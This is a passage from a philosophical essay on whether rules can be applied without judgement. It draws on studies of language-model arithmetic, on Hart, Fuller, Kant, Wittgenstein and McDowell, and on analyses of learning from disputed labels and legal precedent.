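If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The formula contains no point at which the model stops understanding the task, though a reader could easily mistake the drop on a graph for one.

The formula fitted nearly all of Raju and Netrapalli's results, including tasks in which the prompt spelled out the algorithm. This is not conclusive, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and other smoothly falling curves might fit as well. The one complete failure, which is perhaps more informative, was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Its accuracy varied erratically with length, and Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it was switching between methods. When they made it follow one algorithm, digit by digit, its errors fitted the formula. If they are right, the model can apply a rule consistently when given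 the procedure, but does not keep to one procedure without such instructions.

They also reduced errors in multiplication by having the model rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 7,869 becomes $7x^3 + 8x^2 + 6x + 9$, which labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The position labels that helped Qwen3-0.6B with addition work in a similar way.

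Models can carry out many more steps of a task when they reason in writing. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model can complete in one response. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. The 35-step failures of Qwen3-32B therefore don't show what all language models can do. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may also be a poor guide to how newer ones perform.

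When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum, and its accuracy no longer fell steeply with length. It still made a few errors when it did not use the tool or copied the result wrongly. With the tool, a general mechanism outside the network does the adding, so the rule for addition guides most of the sums done by the system as a whole.

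### Picking up an unfamiliar rule

Addition appears so often in training data that it is hard to tell which parts of the data taught a language model what it knows about it. An invented rule avoids some of this difficulty. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people learn a made-up adjective such as "wudsy". The learner sees a set of one to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape, decides which are wudsy, and is then given the correct answers before the next set. "Wudsy" might mean blue, or blue or small but not both, or the only medium-sized object in its set.

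There are only 27 combinations of size, colour and shape, so a learner could memorise which ones fit a rule like "blue or small but not both". Memorising combinations can't work for "the only medium-sized object in its set", because the same medium blue circle fits the rule in one set and not in another. The learner has to compare it with the other objects in the set.

In the best existing theory of how people infer rules, the learner builds hypotheses from logical parts such as "and", "or" and "not" and weighs them by probability. Loo and colleagues found in four experiments that language models of various sizes, which had no such parts built in, matched human behaviour at least as well as this theory. The models also made different predictions from the theory about which rules people infer, so they were probably not just carrying out the same procedure in another form.

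The language models' close match with human behaviour is evidence that logical rules guide the models only if such rules guide people, and psychologists disagree about whether they do. People tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and they reason differently about problems with the same logical form when the wording changes. Some psychologists attribute these errors to limited memory and attention, or to how people interpret the question, and think that logical rules still underlie the reasoning. Others think that ordinary reasoning relies on associations. The models could match human behaviour whichever view is correct.

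In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and a Qwen model with and without its thinking mode. The descriptions combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and the prompts contained no example sentences. A system that relied only on which words usually occur together would tend to produce the wrong output. Each model answered 50 times for each rule. At least one model showed clear signs of following every rule, most models did so for most rules, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly.

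This is good evidence against the strongest form of the claim that language models merely recombine familiar word patterns. It is weaker evidence that the described rule guided the models, because many of the outputs moved in the direction the rule required without fully satisfying it. Zimmerman and colleagues also found that familiar wording still strongly influenced the outputs. In the addition case, Qwen3-32B had the rule available but reached the right answer by other means. In these translations, the models had no familiar way to reach the right answer, so when one did translate a sentence exactly, the description very likely contributed.

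## Why applying a rule can take judgement

Zimmerman and colleagues had an answer key for their invented languages, but there is none for whether the rule against vehicles in the park applies to the ambulance. Philosophers have long argued that people need judgement as well as rules to apply a rule like this. Their argument has two premises: the words of a rule do not settle every case, and adding further rules cannot settle the rest. The first premise is well supported. The second has a weaker and a stronger reading, and the best-known argument for it supports only the weaker one.

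### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither people's use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. In Waismann's example, someone says there is a cat next door, goes to look, and strokes the animal until it purrs. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. People's use of the word "cat" doesn't determine which, because they have never had to decide such a case.

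Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. We can draw this line because we know which cases are doubtful. When a word has open texture, we can't foresee which cases will be doubtful. "Mother" caused little difficulty until medicine allowed one woman to produce an egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. People can deal with such a case by deciding whether the word applies, giving it two senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother", but the new usage can have open texture too.

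Waismann thought that even "gold" was open-textured, because chemists might find a substance that passed every test for gold but gave off an unknown kind of radiation. Many philosophers now disagree, because they think "gold" refers to whatever has a certain underlying nature, which scientists can discover, so a strange new sample either is gold or is not. Hanoch Ben-Yami also criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions that have no answer from questions whose answer we don't know. These objections matter less for "vehicle", because people group things as vehicles for their own purposes, much as cooks group tomatoes with lettuce while biologists group them with oranges. Scientists can't discover whether roller skates are vehicles by testing them in a laboratory.

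### The core and the penumbra

Hart applied a similar idea to law. He called the settled part of a word's meaning its core and the debatable cases around it the penumbra. He argued that there must be a core, because people could not use general words to regulate behaviour if a word such as "vehicle" had no standard instance that everyone recognised. There will also be a penumbra, because people keep inventing variants of the standard instance.

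Deduction does not help in the penumbra. If a toy car is a vehicle, it follows that the rule bans it, but "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars", as Hart put it. He imagined a judge who avoids the problem by defining a vehicle, in every context, by three features of an ordinary car: it normally travels on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power. The judge then has to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles, whatever the consequences for the park. He may believe that this result followed from logic alone, but he chose the definition. Hart thought he should have chosen in the light of some social aim, and a decision made that way can be reasonable without being logically conclusive.

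Schauer points out that Hart's penumbra covers two different kinds of doubt. Someone drafting the park rule can foresee arguments about bicycles and roller skates, and could mention them in the rule. Waismann's open texture concerns doubts that nobody foresees, which can arise even about a word that now seems clear. Lawyers often use "open texture" for both, partly because Hart did not clearly separate them. Some rules also have hardly any core. Montana, for example, once had no daytime speed limit for cars beyond requiring a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed.

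### The truck on the pedestal

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller (1958) challenged Hart's account of the clear cases with a hypothetical military truck, mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. Local patriots want the memorial, while other citizens think it would be an eyesore and appeal to the rule against vehicles. A working truck seems as standard a vehicle as any, yet it is far from obvious that the rule excludes this one.

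Fuller concluded that a rule's purpose matters even in the core. He thought we can exclude a noisy car from the park without asking about the rule's purpose because every likely purpose gives the same answer. The rule must exclude the car whether it exists to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot, and it doesn't matter whether the car is a Ford or a Cadillac.

His second example is a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring two men to court. One is a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Only the passenger broke the law as written. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the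 law, and he clearly thought not.

Schauer replies that these examples work only because the words already have a meaning that does not depend on the rule's purpose. The truck is a problem because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. An American lawyer who knows nothing about corporate insolvency can still understand much of a New Zealand insolvency statute at first reading, which would be impossible if words got their meaning afresh each time they were used. Schauer prefers the station example because the passenger was certainly asleep, while someone might say that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle.

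Schauer therefore separates cases in which the words are unclear, such as the roller skates, from cases in which the words are clear but the result seems wrong, such as the sleeping passenger. Courts do not always correct such results. In 1985 the US Supreme Court enforced a deadline for filing "prior to December 31", despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. A legal system may accept some bad results because officials are not trusted to rewrite rules whenever they think they can improve them. Schauer also notes that most applications of rules never reach a court. For example, a family driving a pickup truck to a picnic sees the sign at the park entrance and turns round.

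Hart later conceded that a legal system could use purpose instead of wording to mark out the clear cases, and could then allow the memorial. The remaining disagreement is whether every legal system must work this way, as Fuller thought. Whichever of them is right, applying a rule can still take judgement. Even if Schauer is correct that wording decides most cases, it does not decide all of them. A strict official could settle the ambulance case by adopting a further rule that the words prevail whatever the result, but she would still have to decide whether roller skates are vehicles.

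### One more rule

Making a rule more precise does not always remove the need for judgement. In *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, Licato (2021) tells a story about a residents' association that keeps revising a rule against vehicles, which a robot guard enforces. The robot first snatches a child's toy car, so the association limits the rule to motorised vehicles. The robot then counts a motorised wheelchair as a violation, so the association adds an exception for vehicles that people need for mobility. Next the robot bans a quiet electric motorcycle, although the residents wanted the rule because of noise, and blocks an ambulance. The association then bans motorised devices louder than 75 decibels, subject to "reasonable exceptions". When a group arrives for a charity picnic on scooters that produce 75.1 decibels, the robot still has to judge whether an exception would be reasonable.

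Each revision deals with the latest complaint but introduces new words, such as "device" and "reasonable", that can also be unclear in some cases. The story is invented, so it can't prove that no wording would ever work, but it illustrates why a drafter who has just settled one case has little reason to think the rule now settles every other case.

Immanuel Kant made a more general argument in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. If somebody who lacked this ability asked for general instructions, the instructions would be another rule, and she would need judgement to tell whether the case falls under that one.

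A new keeper at the park who is unsure what counts as a vehicle might receive a second rule, that a vehicle is anything built to carry people or goods. When a visitor arrives with a pushchair, the keeper has to decide whether it was built to carry people in the relevant sense. A third rule about babies would help with pushchairs, but the keeper would still have to recognise the cases it covers. However many rules the keeper receives, she has to apply the last one without a further rule to guide her.

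Kant concluded that a teacher can supply rules but not the ability to use them, which he called "mother-wit". A doctor, a judge or a ruler may know many good rules, and even teach them well, but still apply them wrongly because they lack the talent or have had too little practice with actual cases. Kant thought examples were useful mainly because they sharpen judgement. But he thought they usually do some harm to people's understanding of the rule, because they rarely fit it perfectly and people start using it as a mere formula.

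### Wittgenstein on interpretation

The same regress appears in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, §§198–201). A speaker in §198 asks how a rule can show him what to do at a particular point, since whatever he does will agree with the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that an interpretation cannot support a rule, because it needs support as much as the rule does. If a walker wonders whether to follow a signpost towards its point or away from it, a notice explaining the signpost will help only if he knows how to apply the notice.

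Walkers manage without such a notice because there is a regular practice of using signposts that they have learned. Wittgenstein says in §199 that following a rule is a custom, so it could not be something that only one person had done only once. In §200, he imagines two people from a tribe without games who sit at a chessboard and make all the moves of a chess game. If we saw them, we would say that they were playing chess. He then supposes that they instead yell and stamp their feet in a way we could translate into chess moves, and asks what would justify us in calling that a game.

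Kripke built his sceptical argument about quus on a paradox in §201 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. If every action can be made to agree with a rule, every action can also be made to conflict with it, and it makes no sense to talk about agreement or conflict. Wittgenstein says this rests on a misunderstanding. We keep giving one interpretation after another, as though each would satisfy us until we thought of the next. He takes this to show that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, which we see in what people call following or breaking the rule in actual cases. He suggests that we keep the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

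*The Paradox in PU § 201* reads §201 as the conclusion of the debate that opens in §198, and takes its target to be the idea that understanding always involves interpretation. Many scholars have criticised Kripke for neglecting this part of the passage. Some readers find no theory in it at all. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that the section undermines itself and so should not be used to attribute any definite view of rule-following to Wittgenstein. The regress can be a good argument even if Wittgenstein did not mean to draw a theory from it.

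Kant and Wittgenstein agree that people must at some point apply a rule without consulting another rule. Kant attributes this to a natural talent that practice can sharpen, while Wittgenstein points to training and shared customs. Wittgenstein's conclusion applies most obviously to easy cases, such as that of the family in the pickup truck, who don't need to interpret the sign.

### Can anyone write down what a good person knows?

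In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell used Wittgenstein's remarks to argue that ethical knowledge cannot be codified, meaning stated as a set of principles that a person without that knowledge could apply to get the right answers. He took from Aristotle the idea that general statements about how to behave are true only for the most part. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell regarded this sensitivity as a form of knowledge. However carefully somebody writes a code, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, since her view may never have been one that a formula could capture.

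The rule that we should tell our friends the truth needs an exception for a surprise party, and perhaps another for a friend who is too ill to hear bad news. The exception for illness then needs its own exception if the friend has to make a will. A kind person may handle all these cases well without having a list of exceptions in mind.

McDowell argued that behaviour can be consistent and rational without following a principle, even an unstated one. He used Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly until he reaches 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. We are confident that an ordinary pupil will not do this, although we have observed only a finite number of her correct answers. McDowell thought that this confidence depends on a shared way of life, in which people find the same things natural and agree about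 what counts as going on in the same way, rather than on an understanding that keeps her on course like a set of rails. If arithmetic needs no other support, then kindness can be rational without a formula.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it does not show that kindness has no formula, because the series has one that the pupil's teacher can write down. As evidence that ethics is different, McDowell cites the common experience that codes of conduct go wrong in unexpected cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that people learn words for moral qualities from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in similar ways. They argued that this would be mysterious if the actions had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms. A defender of McDowell could reply that such a description might be too long and irregular to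 guide anyone, so people would still need judgement in practice even though a code exists in principle.

### What the regress proves

Kant's regress proves that nobody can apply rules only by consulting other rules. If the park keeper had to look up how to apply each rule before she applied it, she would never reach a decision. But it might still be possible to state her decisions as rules. An observer who watched her might write down "admit ambulances that are answering a call", and that rule could fit every decision she made about ambulances, even though she had never consulted it.

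The regress also arises for addition. Someone using the school method has to recognise when a column comes to more than 9. We could give her a rule for recognising this, but she would have to apply that rule too. Yet anybody can write down the procedure for addition in full, so the regress does not show that judgement cannot be stated as rules. Kant treated mathematics as an exception among the subjects taught, because people can specify in advance the cases to which its rules apply, but the regress does not explain why mathematics should be an exception.

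Lewis Carroll published a similar puzzle about logic in 1895. His Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows from the others. The Tortoise accepts this premise too, then asks for another. The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion is different from accepting another premise. Hardly anyone takes the story to show that the rules of logic can't be written down.

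The stronger claim, that no set of rules can state what good judgement requires, therefore needs other support. Suppose only the ten yes/no features in the keeper's records could ever matter. A table with 1,024 entries would then state her judgement completely, however subtle it was. The table fails only if something outside the ten features can matter, such as a jogger's heart attack or a plan for a war memorial. Open texture gives us reason to expect this, because it implies that no list of features is certain to be complete. It also applies to any rules we add, since those consist of words too.

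Open texture supports the conclusion that nobody today can write a rule in ordinary words that is guaranteed to settle every case that could arise. This is enough to explain why courts and park keepers need judgement. But a rule without that guarantee might still happen to give the right answer in every case that does arise, and a later rule could always record the decisions people had already made by judgement. Neither open texture nor the regress settles whether some enormous description would match good judgement everywhere.

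The word "judgement" can also mean different things in the two premises. In Kant's sense, we use judgement whenever we recognise that a case falls under a rule, including when the keeper sees that a family car is a vehicle. We use interpretive judgement only where the rule's words leave the matter open. The regress shows that we always need judgement in Kant's sense, but only open texture shows that we sometimes need the interpretive kind.

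### What judgement adds to a mechanism

A pocket calculator also stops the regress. The circuit for one column of a binary sum receives two digits and a carry, each 0 or 1. It produces a 1 in the answer if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and passes a carry to the next column if at least two are. The input voltages cause the output voltages directly, so the circuit needs no further rule for what counts as "at least two".

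A mechanism can end the regress for the park rule too, so ending it takes no judgement. Suppose the council installs a barrier that closes in front of anything heavier than 200 kg. The barrier gives a definite result for every arrival, including the ambulance, without interpreting the word "vehicle". A keeper who tossed a coin would also reach a decision every time. Hart thought that decisions made blindly enough would "scarcely deserve the name", and that a judge might as well toss a penny.

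Neither the barrier nor the coin connects the decision to the reasons for it. The keeper admits an ambulance on its way to a patient, but turns it away if the driver just wants a short cut to lunch. She can explain the difference, and she might change her mind if somebody pointed out that the patient could be reached more safely by road. The barrier stops the ambulance in both situations. An engineer could add a device that opens it for a siren, but it would still stop a doctor rushing to the scene in her own car. The design can include every reason the engineer foresees, but the keeper can also respond to reasons nobody had listed.

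Licato's robot fails in a related way when a gang arrives on very similar small mopeds. It bans half of the mopeds and ignores the rest, because its confidence that a moped is a vehicle is just above 50% for those it bans and just below 50% for the others. An inspector can trace the difference to slight variations in colour or noise, but these don't justify treating the riders differently.

Licato's remedy is for a system to construct arguments for and against each reading of a rule. For the charity picnic, these would draw on the ordinary meaning of the words, earlier decisions, analogies and the purpose of the rule. One argument for admitting the scooters is that police rarely stop a driver going 75.1 miles per hour where the limit is 75. One argument against is that an exception would make enforcement less consistent. The robot would also have to base its decision on these arguments, rather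 than decide first and then search for arguments to defend it.

Somebody still has to decide which arguments are stronger. A rule for weighing them would itself have to be applied, so the regress returns, and the keeper must eventually put one consideration ahead of another without a further rule. At that point she acts without one, as the calculator does. Unlike the calculator, she has by then considered the patient, the doctor's car and the purpose of the rule, and she will reconsider if she learns that she has missed something. She can do all this and still be a physical mechanism, as her brain presumably is. The barrier lacks judgement because it responds only to weight, and the regress gives no reason to think that every mechanism must be so limited.

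## Whether learning from judged cases captures judgement

The council could train a system on the keeper's past decisions instead of installing a barrier that responds to weight. Statistical learning theory assumes that every example comes with a correct answer, so somebody has to decide the answer in a disputed case.

People who doubt that such a system could judge make three different claims: that statistical learning theory does not describe how people settle a disputed answer, that no formal theory could describe it, and, most ambitiously, that no learned system could exercise judgement at all. There is a good case for the first claim, but we can infer little from it about what a learned system could do.

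### When 40% of judges disagree

Suppose 60% of competent judges think an ambulance on its way to a patient breaks the rule against vehicles in the park. They say an ambulance is plainly a vehicle and the council could have written an exception. The other 40% know the same facts but think there is no violation, because the rule exists to protect people in the park. For each such case, a developer asks one randomly chosen judge and records the answer as the label.

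A predictor that answers "violation" with probability $q$ then has an expected error of

$$0.4q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 - 0.2q.$$

This is lowest when $q = 1$. The best predictor therefore always says "violation", and its risk on these cases is 0.40.

The calculation is the same as for guessing a person's sex from a height of 1.70 metres. Those errors arise because height leaves out relevant information, and a further measurement would remove most of them. The risk would also be 0.40 if all the judges agreed about ambulances but ticked the wrong box four times in ten, and asking them again would expose the slips. The judges who disagree about the ambulance aren't missing any facts and haven't made any slips. Each side thinks the other is mistaken and can say why. Learning theory gives the same number in all these situations, so it
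 treats as noise what the judges regard as a disagreement about reasons.

This way of scoring also gives odd results for the judges. Against these labels, a judge in the majority has an error of 0.40 and a judge in the minority has an error of 0.60, which is worse than tossing a coin. The judges' average error is 0.48, so the predictor beats the average judge. A developer could advertise this as better-than-human performance, although the predictor's only advantage is that it always sides with the majority.

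The error also depends on how the developer collects the labels. If each label is the majority verdict of three judges chosen at random, the label is "violation" about 65% of the time, and the lowest possible error falls to 35%. With panels of 101 judges, the lowest possible error falls to about 2%. The labels then show almost none of the disagreement, although the judges are as divided as before.

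Learning theory can represent disagreement more fully than this. With the logarithmic loss, the best predictor outputs a probability of 0.6, which at least shows a user that judges are divided. If the developer adds the judge's name to the features, the risk may fall to zero. The system can then predict what Judge Brown will say, but the prediction does not help her decide what to say. In each version the theory starts from labels that people have already supplied, so it does not describe how they settle a disputed answer, and it was not designed to do so.

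### The question behind the label

A label can also depend on what the developer asks. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for a block of flats and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three features, and anything with at least one of them broke the rule. The pet code, for example, excluded any dog that was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

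One group of participants looked at a picture of a dog, without seeing the rule, and said which of the three features it had. The researchers worked out from their answers whether the dog broke the rule. Another group read the rule, said whether the dog broke it, and then said which features justified their verdict. Each rule had 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 people labelled each one under each set of instructions. The study had 3,373 participants in total.

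In all four settings, the descriptions implied more violations than people found when they judged directly. The two methods should have produced the same results if judging were just a matter of spotting features and applying the rule. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the individual meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed, the groups differed significantly on 63%.

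The vagueness of words like "large" does not explain the gap. If people simply had different ideas of a large dog, about the same proportion of each group should have called a given dog large. Lack of context does not explain the gap either. A further group knew when describing the dogs that the question was whether the animals would be out of place in small indoor spaces, and their labels still differed from the verdicts. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether the researchers asked about violation or compliance, or whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features.

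Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict can harm somebody. Suppose a participant is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If she is only describing it, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should say it is large. If she thinks that wrongly banning a dog is twice as bad as wrongly admitting one, she should find a violation only when she is more than two-thirds sure, so she should let this dog in.

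The paper concludes that normative judgement is a holistic process that cannot be neatly divided into finding facts and applying a rule. Its own explanation supports a more modest conclusion. The participants may have found the facts and applied the rule exactly as written, but required more certainty before deciding that someone had broken it. Learning theory can allow for this by giving the two kinds of mistake different weights. Somebody still has to decide how much worse it is to ban a harmless dog than to allow one that breaks the rule, and the theory takes that number as given, just as it takes the labels.

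Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text networks on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted the direct verdicts. Networks trained on descriptions were less accurate and found too many violations. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as they would have from adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the training data. The researchers found descriptive labels used in systems for enforcing dress codes on construction sites, detecting toxic comments and supervising online exams. They suspect this is standard practice, but developers disclose too little to prove it.

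Developers can reduce disagreement among annotators by giving them detailed instructions. Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished between asking annotators for their own view of what is hateful and asking them to apply a single standard, such as a platform's content policy. When annotators agree because they are applying the same standard, their agreement mostly reflects the views of whoever wrote it.

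The participants were online workers in the United States and Canada, not judges, and the researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present. The gaps might well be smaller for a random sample of dogs or meals. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the way developers ask for labels partly determines which labels count as "correct". Networks trained on verdicts predicted verdicts better, so the experiment is not evidence against learning from them.

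### When a ruling changes later answers

Legal decisions also affect one another, whereas the standard guarantees assume that examples are independent. Suppose that the first court in a town to hear an ambulance case has a 60% chance of finding a violation, and that later courts must follow its ruling. The next 100 ambulance cases will then all be violations or none will be. If the courts decided independently, there would be about a 97% chance of between 50 and 70 violations. The 100 decisions therefore provide no more information about what judges in general think than the first ruling did. A system that is right about every ambulance case in this town could also be wrong about every one in the next town.

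*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes an account of precedent that explains how one ruling constrains another. The philosopher John Horty developed it from a proposal by Grant Lamond. In this account, a ruling ranks the reasons on each side of a case. If a court decides that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation, the court has ranked danger above recreation.

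Suppose the next case concerns a motorised scooter that is as dangerous as the moped and is also used for recreation. The court has to ban it, because danger outweighed recreation in the moped case. A child's tricycle is recreational but not dangerous, so the court has no reason to ban it and cannot do so. An ambulance raises the need to reach a patient, which no earlier court has weighed, so the court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

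The court may admit the ambulance because the emergency outweighs the danger, or ban it because the danger outweighs the emergency. Either way, a later court must rule the same way on a fire engine if those are the only two reasons that apply. On this account, neither label for the fire engine was correct before the ambulance ruling. The usual picture of a sample treats each label as a possibly noisy report of an existing answer, so it does not fit a ruling that helps to create the answer.

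Courts can also reverse themselves. Suppose the 40% eventually persuade everyone that ambulances are no violation. The old predictor still outputs "violation", so its error rises from 0.40 to 1. The bound for a change of distribution adds the old error, the divergence and the best joint error. The divergence is zero because the ambulances have not changed. The best joint error is 0.60, because always outputting "no violation" gives an error of 0.60 before the change and 0 after it. The bound on the new error is therefore $0.40 + 0 + 0.60 = 1$, which is correct but guarantees nothing, since an error rate can never exceed 1.

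Theorists have extended the mathematics to targets that drift slowly and even to sequences of examples that an opponent chooses. This work can show how quickly a learner might adapt after the courts change direction. But it takes the new labels as given, and it doesn't distinguish between a court that has heard a better argument and one that has only gained new members.

Heydari and Leowald argue that the area left open will shrink as precedents accumulate and the ranking becomes more complete. This should happen if new cases keep raising the same reasons. But "vehicle" is open-textured, so new cases can also raise reasons that no court has ranked, and the area could grow instead.

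### Representing the argument

Horty's account is a formal theory that represents reasons directly, so it casts doubt on the claim that no formal theory could describe how people settle disputes. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have developed other formal theories that represent the arguments on each side.

In *Legal interpretation and AI*, Janeček and Sartor (2026) describe an earlier kind of program, an expert system, with the rule that vehicles are prohibited in the park. When a bicycle arrives, the program can ask the user whether it is a vehicle. Or an engineer can add a rule in advance that every bicycle is a vehicle, which transfers the power to interpret the law from the official at the gate to the engineer. The program will then also ban a small child's bicycle unless somebody has provided for exceptions. Because it deduces its conclusions from a consistent set of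 rules, it cannot contain two incompatible readings of "vehicle" and compare them.

A formal model of argument can contain both. In Janeček and Sartor's example, an official stops a boy, Tom, from riding his small bicycle into the park. The official's argument starts from a canon, a general principle for interpreting laws, that words should be read in a way that fits ordinary language unless there is a stronger reason against it. The next premise is that reading "vehicle" to include bicycles fits ordinary language. The official concludes that bicycles are vehicles, so Tom's bicycle is a vehicle and the rule bans it.

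Tom's side relies on a different canon, which recommends the reading that fits the rule's purpose, again unless there is a stronger reason against it. They argue that excluding children's bicycles from "vehicle" fits that purpose, because families can then enjoy the park more and nobody else loses much peace or safety. They conclude that Tom's bicycle is not a vehicle.

To resolve the conflict, the model labels every argument "in" or "out". An argument is in if and only if no argument that is in attacks it, and an argument cannot attack a stronger rival. Janeček and Sartor assume that Tom's argument from purpose is stronger here. The official's argument therefore cannot attack it, so Tom's argument is in. Tom's argument does attack the official's, which is therefore out, together with the conclusion that Tom's bicycle is a vehicle.

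The same rules give other results if we change the assumption about strength.

| Stronger argument | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tom's argument attacks the official's | The bicycle is not a vehicle |
| Ordinary language | The official's argument attacks Tom's | The bicycle is a vehicle |
| Neither | Each attacks the other | Two consistent labellings, one favouring each side |

If the arguments are equally strong, they cannot both be in, because an argument that is in would then attack each of them. They cannot both be out, because no argument that is in would then attack them. This leaves two labellings, each with one argument in and the other out.

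Unlike an error rate of 0.40, a model like this shows what the two sides disagree about and which change would alter the result. If the official produced evidence that children on bicycles keep knocking people over, Tom's premise about safety would fail, and so would his argument. The evidence would make no difference to someone who already accepted it but thought that ordinary language should prevail.

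However, people have to make most of the important judgements. They choose which arguments to enter, and decide whether excluding children's bicycles really fits the purpose of the rule and which argument is stronger. Janeček and Sartor note that such models can include arguments about strength, for example that purpose usually prevails over ordinary language. These arguments have premises and strengths of their own, so Kant's regress recurs. If 60% of judges put wording first and 40% put purpose first, the model can be used to derive each group's verdict from its premises, but it doesn't determine which group to follow.

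Heydari and Leowald accept a similar limit in a system they propose, where a language model translates legal texts into a formal language and a separate program checks the result. For a calculation such as a filing deadline, the program can prove that the answer follows from the formal rules. For a disputed question, it can confirm only that the argument includes every required step and that each step follows from the earlier ones. Reasonable people may still reject the premises. Licato would define the correct interpretation as the one whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat. This definition has the advantage of basing correctness on reasons rather than on how many judges agree, but somebody has to judge when an argument has been defeated.

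Existing formal theories describe part of how people settle a disputed answer quite well, so the claim that no formal theory could describe this process is too strong. It is more plausible that no formal theory could derive the answer to every hard case from premises that everyone accepts. In some hard cases the judges may share too few premises to settle the matter, and then an informal theory could not derive the answer from those premises either.

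### Law as argument, not prediction

A developer could accept these limits and train a system only to predict what judges will decide. Many legal scholars object that this rests on a misunderstanding of law. They see a legal decision as a conclusion that its author defends with reasons, so they don't consider even a correct forecast to be a legal decision.

In *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI* (artificial legal intelligence), the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt (2021) argues that legal judgement is not computable, but that people can make it computable in various ways and the choice between them matters. A developer gives the system a target, such as agreement with past rulings, and the system calculates how to reach it. Judges also rank and weigh considerations, but nobody gives them the target beforehand, and working out which consideration is more serious is part of their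 job.

Counting also depends on earlier decisions about what to count. Whoever prepares the keeper's records for training has to decide whether to count an ambulance turned away during an emergency the same way as one turned away because its driver wanted a short cut. Hildebrandt worries that such decisions are mostly hidden inside the finished system, where the people it affects cannot contest them.

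In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, written for the computational law research project COHUBICOL, McBride argues that accurate predictions are not evidence of legal reasoning. Some systems for predicting judgments reportedly exceed 90% accuracy, although she notes that properly designed experiments usually give lower figures. She would make the same objection to a perfect predictor. A ruling changes what people are entitled to do because a court with the authority to make it has followed the proper procedure, whereas a forecast has no such effect. She thinks that if people start to treat forecasts as rulings, they replace law with statistics.

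Suppose that all judges in the 60/40 case start using the best predictor to decide ambulance cases. They now find a violation in every case, so the next training sample contains no disagreement and the predictor's measured error falls from 0.40 to zero, even though nobody has answered the minority's argument. The predictor was useful in the first place because the judges it learned from were trying to work out what the rule required, not to guess what other judges would say.

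A judge also has to justify her decision to the people it affects, partly so that they can appeal. Researchers have techniques for finding which features most influenced a network's output, but a cause of a decision may not be a reason for it. If a technique showed that the colour of the ambulance had decided the outcome, the driver would have grounds for an appeal. A language model can write a well-reasoned opinion, but this doesn't prove that those reasons produced the verdict. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote out steps for adding two numbers that would have led to a different sum from the one it gave.

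These are good arguments against letting a predictor decide disputed cases, but not against every use of prediction. A cyclist who wants to avoid a fine needs to know what the keeper will do, and a client deciding whether to sue may find an estimate of her chances more useful than an argument about what the law should be. A court could also use a predictor to find the cases on which judges are likely to disagree and give those more attention. For family cars and other clear cases, a good predictor will give the same answer as a judge, and nobody is likely to ask for an argument.

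### Could a learned system judge?

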